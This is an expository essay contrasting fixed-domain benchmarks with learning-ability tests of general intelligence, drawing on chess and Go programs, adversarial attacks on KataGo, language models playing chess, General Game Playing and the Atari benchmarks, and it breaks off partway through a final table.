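# Learning-Ability Tests and Fixed-Domain Benchmarks as Measures of General Intelligence

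## What a fixed benchmark measures and what a learning test measures

Most tests that researchers use to compare AI systems are of two kinds. A fixed-domain benchmark measures skill at a known task or set of tasks. Chess is the standard example. Its rules are public and do not change, so a team can spend ten years preparing a program for it. A learning-ability test measures how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. People have offered results of both kinds as evidence of general intelligence, the ability to cope with a wide range of problems, including ones nobody planned for. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the same score.

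Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces the two kinds of test to different goals that two founders of AI set for the field. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks that require intelligence when people do them. John McCarthy, in a later researcher's paraphrase, wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". A chess program can fully meet Minsky's goal without meeting McCarthy's.

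Skill is how well a system performs a given task now. Learning ability is the rate at which it gains new skill from its priors and experience. Priors are what the system brings to the task, whether a programmer wrote them in or the system learned them earlier on something else. Experience is the data or practice it receives on the task itself. According to *PotARCin* (2026), in the ARC puzzles, small problems on coloured grids, a few solved examples are the experience and the rule the solver infers from them is the skill.

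### A table and a learner

Consider two imaginary programs that play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). One is a lookup table in which its programmer has listed a safe move for every position that can arise, so it never loses. The other is a learner that started with only the legal moves and adjusted its play over two hundred practice games until it, too, stopped losing. A benchmark that counts losses now gives them the same score, which is correct because they are equally skilled at this game.

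Suppose the rule is then reversed, so that whoever completes a line of three loses, and each program gets another two hundred practice games. The table still plays for lines of three in the last game, exactly as it did in the first. The learner also starts badly, because it was trained on the old game, but it adjusts after each loss and plays reasonably well after about a hundred games. A child might reach that level in five. A learning-ability test would record these three results, which a benchmark for the original game would miss.

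Real programs are seldom complete lookup tables, and in a large domain they can't be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports a calculation by McDermott that a table able to hold up one side of a conversation for fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. But an incomplete table can still produce good performance in a large domain. Chollet describes one that stores many situations, each with a suitable action, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. Such a program generalizes a little, to situations close to those it has stored. He argues that this is enough to beat any task for which developers can generate unlimited data, including any video game.

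The approximate table is a narrow solution, meaning a program, training set or add-on that passes a test without giving the system ability outside it. In Chollet's account, developers can raise a system's skill at a task by writing more knowledge of the task into the program or by giving it more data about the task, and neither has to improve the system's ability to handle anything else. A narrow solution can also outperform a more general one. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares two newcomers to a town: Alice memorizes the routes she needs, and Beth studies the map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, and a benchmark made of those routes would rank her first until a road closed and she had to find a new route.

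Chollet argues that people expected skill at chess to indicate general intelligence because it does in humans. No one is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it at a high level must have learned it, using abilities that would have served for many other things. A program can choose the same moves without having those abilities. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. Skill is still worth measuring, and strength at chess is the right test for a buyer who wants only a chess machine.

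### Keeping the tasks from the developers

The reversed game separates the two programs only if the table's author doesn't know about it in advance. With an afternoon's notice, the author could write a second table. The test therefore has to be new to the developers as well as to the system. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, which is success in situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developer. Only the second counts as learning ability here, because it treats the developer's prior knowledge as part of what the system started with.

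Adding more tasks makes a benchmark harder to prepare for, but not impossible. If a benchmark consists of fifty published games, developers can prepare for all fifty, and Chollet concludes that such a collection still measures skill.

The usual remedy is a private set, a batch of test tasks that the designers withhold from developers. Testing a commercial model often means sending it the tasks over the company's external interface, where they might leak, so some designers keep a semi-private set for that purpose and guard the rest more closely. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on a test made of unfamiliar games, describes a program that the foundation released to show why the difference between public and private tasks matters. Like the noughts-and-crosses table but on a larger scale, the program relies on stored moves, and it scores 100% on every public game by replaying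 recorded human play. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-ceiling results from AI agents on the same public games. It cautions that two of the models came out after the games did and their training data may have included them, so the results establish that the public set is saturated but leave performance on the private sets unknown.

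Testing systems on both familiar and new tasks can separate memorization from generalization, which a single score on familiar tasks cannot do. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gives systems a long stream of puzzles, freezes them, and then tests them on fresh instances of those puzzles to measure memorization and on 100 puzzles that were never in the stream to measure generalization. On the unseen puzzles, keeping notes and saved programs helped little or not at all, while training the model itself on a teacher's moves helped considerably.

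### What a pass is worth

A test discriminates when it gives clearly different results for general and narrow systems. This comes in degrees, and a single number expresses the degree. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the chance that a general system passes, divided by the chance that a narrow one does:

likelihood ratio = P(pass, if general) ÷ P(pass, if narrow)

Multiplying the starting odds that a system is general by the ratio gives the odds after a pass. If the starting odds are 1 to 9, a 10% chance, a pass with a ratio of 2 raises them to 2 to 9. A pass with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however impressive the performance looked.

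Suppose that out of 1,000 systems, 100 are general and 900 are narrow, so a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being general. Suppose also that 90% of the general systems pass each of three tests, and that the tests differ only in how many narrow systems pass.

| Invented test | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "general" after a pass | After a fail |
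|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known game, purpose-built entrants | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 (90%) | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| New tasks, no preparation | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 (5%) | 18 | 67% | 1% |
| The same kind of new tasks, after developers have prepared | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 (60%) | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |

On the known game, 900 systems pass and 90 of them are general, so a pass leaves the estimated probability that a system is general at 10%. On the new tasks, only 135 systems pass and 90 of them are general, or about 67%. After developers work on that kind of task, the share of narrow systems that pass rises to 60%, and a pass raises the estimate from 10% to only about 14%. The general systems are the same in the second and third rows, and the test appears to be the same too.

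A private set does not by itself prevent the slide from 5% to 60%. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes preparing for particular known tasks from preparing for a whole style of task, for example by training on many synthetic lookalikes. Developers can do the second without seeing any private task. If the lookalikes cover the style densely enough, every private task closely resembles one of them, and the approximate table can again supply the answers.

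As the last column shows, failing the worn-out test still lowers the estimated probability that a system is general from 10% to about 3%, because general systems rarely fail it. A test can therefore remain quite useful for ruling out general systems after it has lost most of its power to identify them.

How well a fixed benchmark separates general systems from narrow ones depends on the pass rate of the narrow systems built for it. Nearly every program ever written, including any chess program, would fail a Go benchmark, but the programs entered are the ones built to play Go. *General intelligence test*, an essay on the Turing test (in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which), makes a similar point: anyone who has the questions in advance can write an algorithm that answers them well. The essay proposes letting the examiner choose any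 problem outside the machine's domain of competence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a machine that succeeds in many long sessions against varied and skilled judges has a much stronger claim to intelligence than one that passed a single short session, because it is unlikely to be lucky every time. Repetition does guard against luck. In the invented example, a second pass on the unprepared test would raise the estimate from 67% to about 97%, if narrow systems pass by chance and each attempt is independent. But if the 45 narrow systems passed because their developers had happened on a trick, they will pass again, and the estimate will stay near 67% even after a hundred repetitions. The examiner needs different tasks to guard against that kind of preparation.

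Nobody knows the two pass rates for real tests. No machine is undisputedly general, so designers test people to estimate the numerator, the pass rate for general systems. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each of its games and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. This is good evidence that people can solve the games, but weaker evidence that any one person would solve most of them, which is the kind of claim the invented 90% represents. A general system may also fail for reasons unrelated to its generality, such as an unsuitable input format. In the discussion under the *General intelligence test* essay, one participant concedes that the proposed criteria are unfair to the machine and that he can't think of a method that reliably passes general systems and reliably fails narrow ones. The denominator, the pass rate for narrow systems, is even harder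 to estimate, because designers may look for narrow solutions and find none, while a later developer with more time, more data and a prize to win may find one.

These calculations also depend on what "general" means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises the objection that a learning test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle. In the table, a system that learns any new grid puzzle in a minute but can learn nothing else belongs with the 900 narrow systems if the claim is about general intelligence, and with the 100 if the claim is only about grid puzzles. The same pass can therefore be strong evidence for the claim about grid puzzles and weak evidence for the claim about general intelligence. This is consistent with the broader rule in *The Benchmarking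 Epistemology* (2025) that more general conclusions from a score need more evidence. Because generality comes in degrees, any line between the two groups is drawn for convenience, and anyone who quotes a likelihood ratio should say where the line is.

### Three questions for any test

A chess match, a set of grid puzzles and a library of unseen games can all face the same three questions:

1. Does the test discriminate between general and narrow systems?
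2. How did people write a narrow solution that passes it?
3. What did self-improvement contribute to the result?

The likelihood ratio roughly measures how well a test distinguishes general systems from narrow ones. The history of narrow solutions is the best guide to its denominator, the share of narrow systems that can pass. If people have already written a simple program that passes, that share is high, whatever the designers intended.

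A system can get much better at a task without getting any better at learning. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves the means by which it or its successors improve, so gains can build on gains. The noughts-and-crosses learner was not recursively self-improving, because its method of learning stayed as its author wrote it. Its play improved over two hundred games, but it would be no better at learning a third game than it was at learning the first.

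## Chess and Go

Chess appealed to early AI researchers, much as fruit flies appealed to geneticists, because experiments on it were cheap. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) credits the comparison to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, perhaps to placate physicists who resented the computer time he was spending on a chess match. McCarthy imagines a critic telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 that he should breed elephants because they are more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have replied that flies produce a new generation in two weeks, and that thousands live in a bottle and cost little to feed.

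On this view, a strong chess program was a by-product. Researchers would learn about thinking by getting a machine to do some of it in chess, then apply what they learned elsewhere. By 1989, McCarthy judged that this had not happened. Most of the people who built chess programs were sportsmen or makers of commercial chess machines, and neither group had much reason to publish its methods.

McCarthy illustrated the problem with an endgame from a 1974 thesis. A human player plans to walk the white king around a chain of pawns and capture one from behind. The player also notices that most of Black's king moves are irrelevant, because that king has to stay near a white pawn that threatens to become a queen. He asked entrants at the 1989 world computer championship to try the position, and their programs all solved it by brute force within twenty seconds. If the white king had started four moves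 further away, a human would have found the position no harder, since the plan is the same.

### What Deep Blue was made of

Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves with a tree search. It generated the legal moves in the current position, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, for as far ahead as time allowed. An evaluation function scored each position at the end of the tree, and the search worked backwards from those scores, assuming each side would pick its best move. Alpha-beta pruning lets this kind of search skip many positions. If one move guarantees a score of at least +1, and the search finds a reply to a second move that brings the score down to −2, it can skip the other replies to the second move.

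Deep Blue's speed came from special hardware. It was a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 16 chess chips on each node, and together the 480 chips examined about 200 million positions a second. Each chip had circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions. The designers tried to build in every evaluation term they could find in chess books, along with terms for known weaknesses of computer play. They spent most of the time between the 1996 match, which Kasparov won, and the 1997 rematch designing and tuning a new evaluation function.

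Almost all of these parts are useless for another game. A circuit that generates knight moves can't be used in Go, where stones do not move once placed, and neither can a score for king safety. Alpha-beta search is a partial exception because the method is general. It predates Deep Blue, and the best shogi (Japanese chess) programs also used it, but programmers had to write new evaluation functions for shogi.

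Even the search method failed in Go. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, gives about 40 possible moves in a chess position and up to 361 in a Go position. Without pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue could search six moves ahead in chess in about 20 seconds, but the same search from an empty Go board would take about four months. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, recounts that no one could write a good evaluation function for Go by hand either.

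McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He also proposed what amounts to a small learning-ability test, chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He argued that people would play it almost as well as the normal game because they divide a position into regions and think about each one separately. The programs of the time treated the position as a whole and could not have searched the wide board deeply.

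### AlphaGo and the self-play loop

Go programs reached champion strength when developers trained neural networks to evaluate moves and positions. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, used two networks. The policy network, first trained to imitate human experts, gave each move a probability. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo's search used the policy network to choose which moves to examine, then evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and fast simulated games. AlphaGo beat European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

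AlphaGo Zero did without the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that starts with random parameters. It takes in the stones on the board and recent positions, and it outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the result, on a scale where −1 is a loss and +1 a win. Training consists of self-play, in which the program plays against itself, and repeats four steps:

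1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The network guides them, and the program counts how often they try each move.
2. The program turns these counts into move probabilities, π, and picks its move from them.
3. When the game ends, the program stores every position together with its π and the final result, *z*.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* comes closer to π and *v* comes closer to *z*. The adjusted network then guides the next round of games.

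The simulations in the first step are a Monte Carlo tree search. Each one moves down the tree from the current position, always taking the move with the highest sum of two quantities: the average value of the positions found so far beyond that move, and a bonus proportional to *p* ÷ (1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of earlier visits to the move. Because the bonus shrinks with every visit, early simulations are drawn towards moves with a high *p*, while later ones go mostly to moves with a high average value.

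Suppose the network gives three moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The first simulations mostly try A, which turns out to lose a group of stones several moves later. By the end, the counts are 200 for A, 1,300 for B and 100 for C, so π is about 12%, 81% and 6%. These figures become the training target for that position. Because the search looks ahead, the target is usually better than the raw network's first choice. After training, the network favours B immediately, and the next search can use its simulations to explore what happens after B.

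Training lowers a single quantity, the loss:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when the network's move probabilities, *p*, differ from the search's, π. In the example, it falls from about 1.19 to 0.60 as *p* comes to match π. The third penalizes large parameters, θ, to limit overfitting.

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) while the older version used 48. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, 89–11.

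Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was stronger within a day of training. Search still improved play after training, raising the final network's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

AlphaGo Zero's gains compounded because a better network improved the search, which then produced better targets for training the network. The system did not change the learning procedure DeepMind had written, which is one reason researchers disagree about what it implies for recursive self-improvement.

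### One algorithm, three players

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero to play chess, shogi and Go. They used the same network design and settings for each game, except for the amount of random variation in the moves tried during training. They compared AlphaZero with Stockfish, a leading chess engine; Elmo, a champion shogi program; and earlier versions of AlphaGo.

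| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Overtook an earlier program after | Final 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against three-day AlphaGo Zero |

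AlphaZero's training times look short because it used so much hardware. It played its training games on 5,000 TPUs and trained the network on 64 newer ones. In the chess run, it finished roughly 1,400 games every second. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero played around 240 times that many in its nine hours of chess training.

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. This is a fair description of the algorithm, though it had shown its strength only on three two-player board games. Each player it produced was limited to one game, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each. The chess network's input is an 8-by-8 board encoded in 119 layers, and it chooses among 4,672 possible moves. The shogi network's input is a 9-by-9 board encoded in 362 layers,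 and it chooses among 11,259. The chess network could not accept a shogi position as input, and McCarthy's 8-by-32 board would have required another network and another training run.

The programmers also supplied the rules as exact code, which the search used to work out the position after any sequence of moves. This seems a minor objection to the program's generality, since human beginners are given the rules too. The amount of practice is a more serious objection. A chess match measures the strength of the finished player but not the 44 million games it took to train it. Chollet has this omission in mind when he argues that developers can raise a program's skill by training it on more data.

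In 1997 McCarthy wanted tournaments to limit computation severely, perhaps to one second a move on a standard machine, so that programmers would have to replace brute force with ideas. His proposal would not have limited the computing a program did before the tournament. AlphaZero would have suited such a tournament in one respect, because it searched 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish searched 70 million. But it could be that selective only because it had done a vast amount of computing beforehand.

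His expectation for Go also failed. He thought that strong play would require progress on dividing the board into regions, which he considered "absolutely necessary." AlphaGo Zero evaluates the whole board with one network, and nobody programmed a step that divides it. The network may have learned something equivalent, but nobody had to understand how to divide the board for the program to win.

### Blind spots in a superhuman Go program

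Even within Go, KataGo, a program with a superhuman rating, turned out to have elementary gaps. KataGo is freely available and trains by self-play, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

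The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. This is fairly weak evidence of a gap in Go skill, because the trick depended on the scoring rules used for computer Go and worked only when KataGo searched very little. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could not change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

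The second adversary, which is much harder to dismiss, gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

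The adversary is a bad Go player. Amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they rank all players on a single scale. KataGo's weakness is also simple enough for people to exploit. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

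KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
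|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | Ring capture | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring capture | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring capture | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on the two attacks above | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A new ring attack | 512 | 81% |

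In the new trick without a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing. For the last row of the table, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo beat the first eight attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute won 81% of games against it. To a human, the successive ring attacks look alike and are about equally easy to stop, but KataGo apparently learned to stop only particular versions.

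The third defence replaced the network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat that too. Since this ruled out the type of network as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. Even over twenty million games, a program that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits may never explore the positions in which its way of judging groups of stones fails.

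Perfect play at Go is out of reach, so every player has weaknesses, and any player would look bad against an opponent who had studied them for months while they learned nothing. The attacks also leave KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents intact. But a human who lost a ring of stones this way would watch for it in the next game, and players can quickly teach novices the defence. KataGo needed new training, and what it learned transferred poorly to the next ring.

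### Language models at chess

A general-purpose language model can translate a letter, write a program and play some chess, but a chess benchmark measures only the chess. *ChessArena* (2025) ranks Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs, above OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A version of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with extra training in chess ranks fifth, two places ahead of GPT-4.1's best entry. When the testers stopped giving the small model a list of legal moves, 31% of its moves were illegal and it fell to 28th.

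Other tests use engines as the ceiling. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) measures models up to GPT-5 on a range from random legal moves at the bottom to Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's method, at the top. *LLM CHESS* (2025) has more than 50 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moves at random. Only the promising ones then face an engine, whose lowest setting is around Elo 250, a beginner's level. Kaggle Game Arena, which *ChessQA* (2025) describes as a set of large head-to-head leaderboards, compares entrants with each other, so readers cannot tell from first place alone how a model would fare against an engine.

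Narrow training can reverse the ranking even between similar networks. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a chess-trained model that uses Llama, a common language-model design. Its estimated rating from games against Stockfish is 2630, above about 90% of human grandmasters. The paper also cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early general-purpose chatbot model. Taken at face value, these ratings imply that the chess model would score more than 99% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the two estimates come from different tests.

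Passing a hard enough chess test can be evidence against general intelligence, with a likelihood ratio below 1. Suppose the 900 narrow systems in the earlier invented population, which also has 100 general ones, are all chess engines. If 810 of them reach grandmaster strength and only 5 of the general systems do, a pass lowers the chance that a system is general from 10% to about 0.6%. The models in the real tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may play much better. General systems would then rank higher, but a chess rating would be no better at identifying them.

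Some of the low scores reflect formatting errors rather than poor chess. In one *ChessArena* setting, the testers' software could not read 51% of o3's answers because they were in the wrong format, compared with 7% in another setting. A model may have found a good move but lost credit for how it wrote the move down. Chess engines with a fixed output format do not have this problem.

A small change to the question can also remove a chess engine's advantage over language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave several language models a position with a white pawn on White's first rank, where no pawn can legally stand. DeepSeek Chat evaluated it as winning for White, and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also gave evaluations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and correctly explained why it was illegal. Stockfish, which would beat any of these models at chess, scored it as a large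 advantage for White.

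## General game playing and the Atari games

A high chess rating is weak evidence of generality because developers can build a whole program around one game. Researchers have tried two ways of testing programs on many games instead. In the General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, programs played games that their developers had never seen, but the organisers gave the programs the complete rules. In the Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, programs have to discover how old Atari video games work, but developers know all the games. A learning-ability test needs tasks that are new to the developers and has to leave the system something to learn, but the competition met only the first requirement and the Atari games only the second.

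### Rules that arrive with the match

*The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes the goal as creating programs that learn to play many different games skilfully from the rules alone. AAAI, an association of AI researchers, held the competition every year until 2016, and early winners received $10,000. AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2007) announced four preliminary rounds in which each program would play about 80 matches. AAAI (2010) promised "previously unseen games".

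The organisers wrote the rules in a game description language, a notation based on formal logic. These five lines are part of its description of noughts and crosses:

```
legal(P, mark(M, N)) <= true(cell(M, N, b)) & true(control(P))
next(cell(M, N, x))  <= does(white, mark(M, N)) & true(cell(M, N, b))
terminal             <= line(x)
goal(white, 100)     <= line(x)
goal(white, 0)       <= line(o)
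```

The arrow means "if", capital letters are variables and *b* means blank. The first line lets player P mark the square in row M and column N if that square is blank and it is P's turn. The second line puts an x in a blank square when White marks it. The third ends the game when someone completes a line of x's, and the last two give White 100 points for a line of x's and none for a line of o's. Further lines define the starting position, Black's moves and scores, draws, and what counts as a line.

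At the start of a match, a central server sent each program the game's description and the program's role, but not the game's name. The server gave each program perhaps 90 seconds to prepare and then perhaps 30 seconds for each move. If a program didn't answer in time, the server chose a legal move for it. The games included single-player mazes, chess variants, and games with both partners and opponents.

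These conditions ruled out narrow solutions like Deep Blue, which won at chess but could not have read a game description. The competition therefore distinguished very well between programs built for one game and programs that could play many.

### Why random play won

A program in the competition still needed a way to judge positions in a game it had received a minute earlier. The first two winners, Cluneplayer and Fluxplayer, built evaluation functions automatically from the rules. This is risky because a feature that helps in one game can hurt in another. Having more pieces is usually good in chess but bad in the variant where a player wins by losing them all. *IJCAI09 Tutorial* (2009), a set of slides on general game playing, lists "Learning by Simulation" as a line of research separate from generating evaluation functions.

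Simulation soon took over. Cadiaplayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 using Monte Carlo tree search, and most of the other later winners used it too. AlphaGo's version of this search relied on trained networks, but nobody can train a useful network in 90 seconds. A general game player instead finishes each simulated game with random moves and records the final score. To decide which move to simulate next, it typically picks the one with the highest value of

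average score + *C* √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

where *N* is the number of simulations so far from the position, *n* is the number that tried this move, and *C* sets how much the program explores. Suppose that after 100 simulations, move A has an average score of 0.60 from 80 tries and move B has 0.50 from 20. With *C* at 0.5, A comes to 0.72 and B to 0.74, so the program tries B next, in case its low average was bad luck.

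The method needs only the legal moves, their effects, the conditions that end the game and the scores, all of which are in the game's description. Nobody has to specify what a good position looks like, because every simulation ends in a real result. The program can also stop when its time runs out and play the move it has tried most. But because the simulations use random moves, a move that loses to a single precise reply will look safe until the search has tried that reply often enough.

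The reversed game of noughts and crosses, in which whoever completes a line loses, shows how little learning general game playing involves. The organisers could reverse the game by swapping the 100s and 0s in four lines of its description. In the earlier example, the learner needed about a hundred practice games to adjust, and a child might need five. A general game player would need none, because noughts and crosses has only about 5,000 positions and the program could search the whole game before its first move. Judged by the number of practice games, it would be the best learner of the three, but it would have learned nothing from experience and only worked out the consequences of the rules in the description.

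The simulations could be called a form of practice, since the program's estimates improved as it ran more of them. The improvement lasted only for the match unless a developer added a way to carry lessons over, which was difficult when the server did not identify the games or the opponents. The search procedure stayed the same, so there was no recursive self-improvement.

The competition tested general search well but learning poorly. Its champions could play any game written in the description language, but they could not have played Pong from the picture on a screen.

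### The Atari games and the human baseline

The Arcade Learning Environment runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A program receives the screen images and the score, and it controls the joystick. Nobody tells it which shape on the screen is the player or what earns points. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats the designers' reasons for choosing these games: they are varied, each is interesting enough to resemble a practical problem, and outsiders made them, so researchers could not tailor them to their own methods. The usual full set has 57 games.

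One game counts goals and another awards points by the thousand, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (program − random) ÷ (human − random)

Normalised scores set random play at 0% and the human reference at 100%. In Skiing, where scores are negative because they depend on the time taken, random play scores −17,098 and the human −4,337. Agent57, a DeepMind program, scored −4,289. That is 12,809 points better than random play, compared with 12,761 for the human, so its normalised score is 100.4%. A perfect run would score only about 108%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so a program that scores 400 gets 1,383%.

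Because the scale has no common ceiling, a program can have a high average without learning every game. One that scored 1,383% in Breakout and 0% in a second game would average 692%. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, averaged 5,662% across the 57 games, higher than Agent57's 4,766%, but played Venture no better than a random program. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also report a mean with each score capped at 100%, which is 90% for MuZero and 100% for Agent57.

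The human reference scores are fairly low. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) says the usual scores come from professional players and were published with DQN, an early DeepMind program. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reference as a person with two hours of play, and puts the average of the human world records at about 123,000% on the same scale. "Above human level" on Atari thus means better than someone who recently started playing, which is a low standard for skill but a useful one for learning speed.

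### Forty-one years of Skiing

DQN, short for deep Q-network, was the first program to reach human level in many of the games. Its network estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each possible action *a* on a screen *s*: the points the program can expect from then on, with later points counting for less. After each action, training moves this estimate towards a target:

target = points just scored + γ × (highest *Q* on the next screen)

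The discount factor, γ, is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, an action scores nothing and the best value on the next screen is 5, the target is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. If the current estimate is 4, training raises it toward 4.95. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from the moment of scoring to the moves that led there. The program stores its past play and trains on it repeatedly.

This works badly when points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions to score, so an untrained agent pressing buttons at random has no value to spread. Agent57 adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, which rewards exploration even before the agent has scored. It learns 32 ways of playing at once, each with its own weight on the bonus and its own γ, and a controller chooses among them based on recent scores.

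The value of γ matters in Skiing because the program receives its score only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for every gate it missed. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004% of its full value, so the program has almost no reason to steer through a gate. With γ at 0.9999, it counts for 90%. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that a related program could exceed the human score in Skiing with the higher setting, but that using it for every game made training very unstable. Agent57's controller can choose the higher setting for only the games where it helps.

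The controller changes how Agent57 learns during training, a small step towards self-improvement. But it chooses from 32 settings that the designers supplied, and it cannot add new ones or improve how it chooses. Agent57 trains from scratch on each game, so nothing it learns on one game helps with the next.

Agent57 was the first trained neural network program to beat the human reference score on all 57 games. It beat that score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, and on the last, Skiing, after 78 billion. At the console's 60 frames a second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of continuous play of one game. A person reached nearly the same score after about two hours.

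The same team later measured progress by how much play a program needs to reach a fixed score, an idea related to the action efficiency that ARC-AGI-3 measures. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) rebuilt Agent57 as a program called MEME, which passed the human score on every game within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. The reduction in play compared with Agent57 ranged from 9 times in Road Runner to 721 times in Skiing.

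Agent57 and MEME both passed all 57 games, so a count of games passed would not show the 200-fold difference in the number of frames they practiced on.

### A two-hour limit

The Atari 100k benchmark measures the difference another way, by fixing the amount of practice and comparing the scores. As *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes it, a program gets 400,000 frames in each of 26 games and normally chooses an action every four frames, for a total of 100,000 decisions per game. This is a little under two hours of play per game at the console's normal speed.

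The program in *EfficientZero V2* (2024) has a mean normalised score of 243% and a median of 129% under this limit, and it beats the human reference in 15 of the 26 games. The table compares it with Agent57 at two points in much longer training runs, using the Agent57 figures that Kapturowski and colleagues published.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2, 400,000 frames | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames |
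|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | −15.0 | 20.3 |
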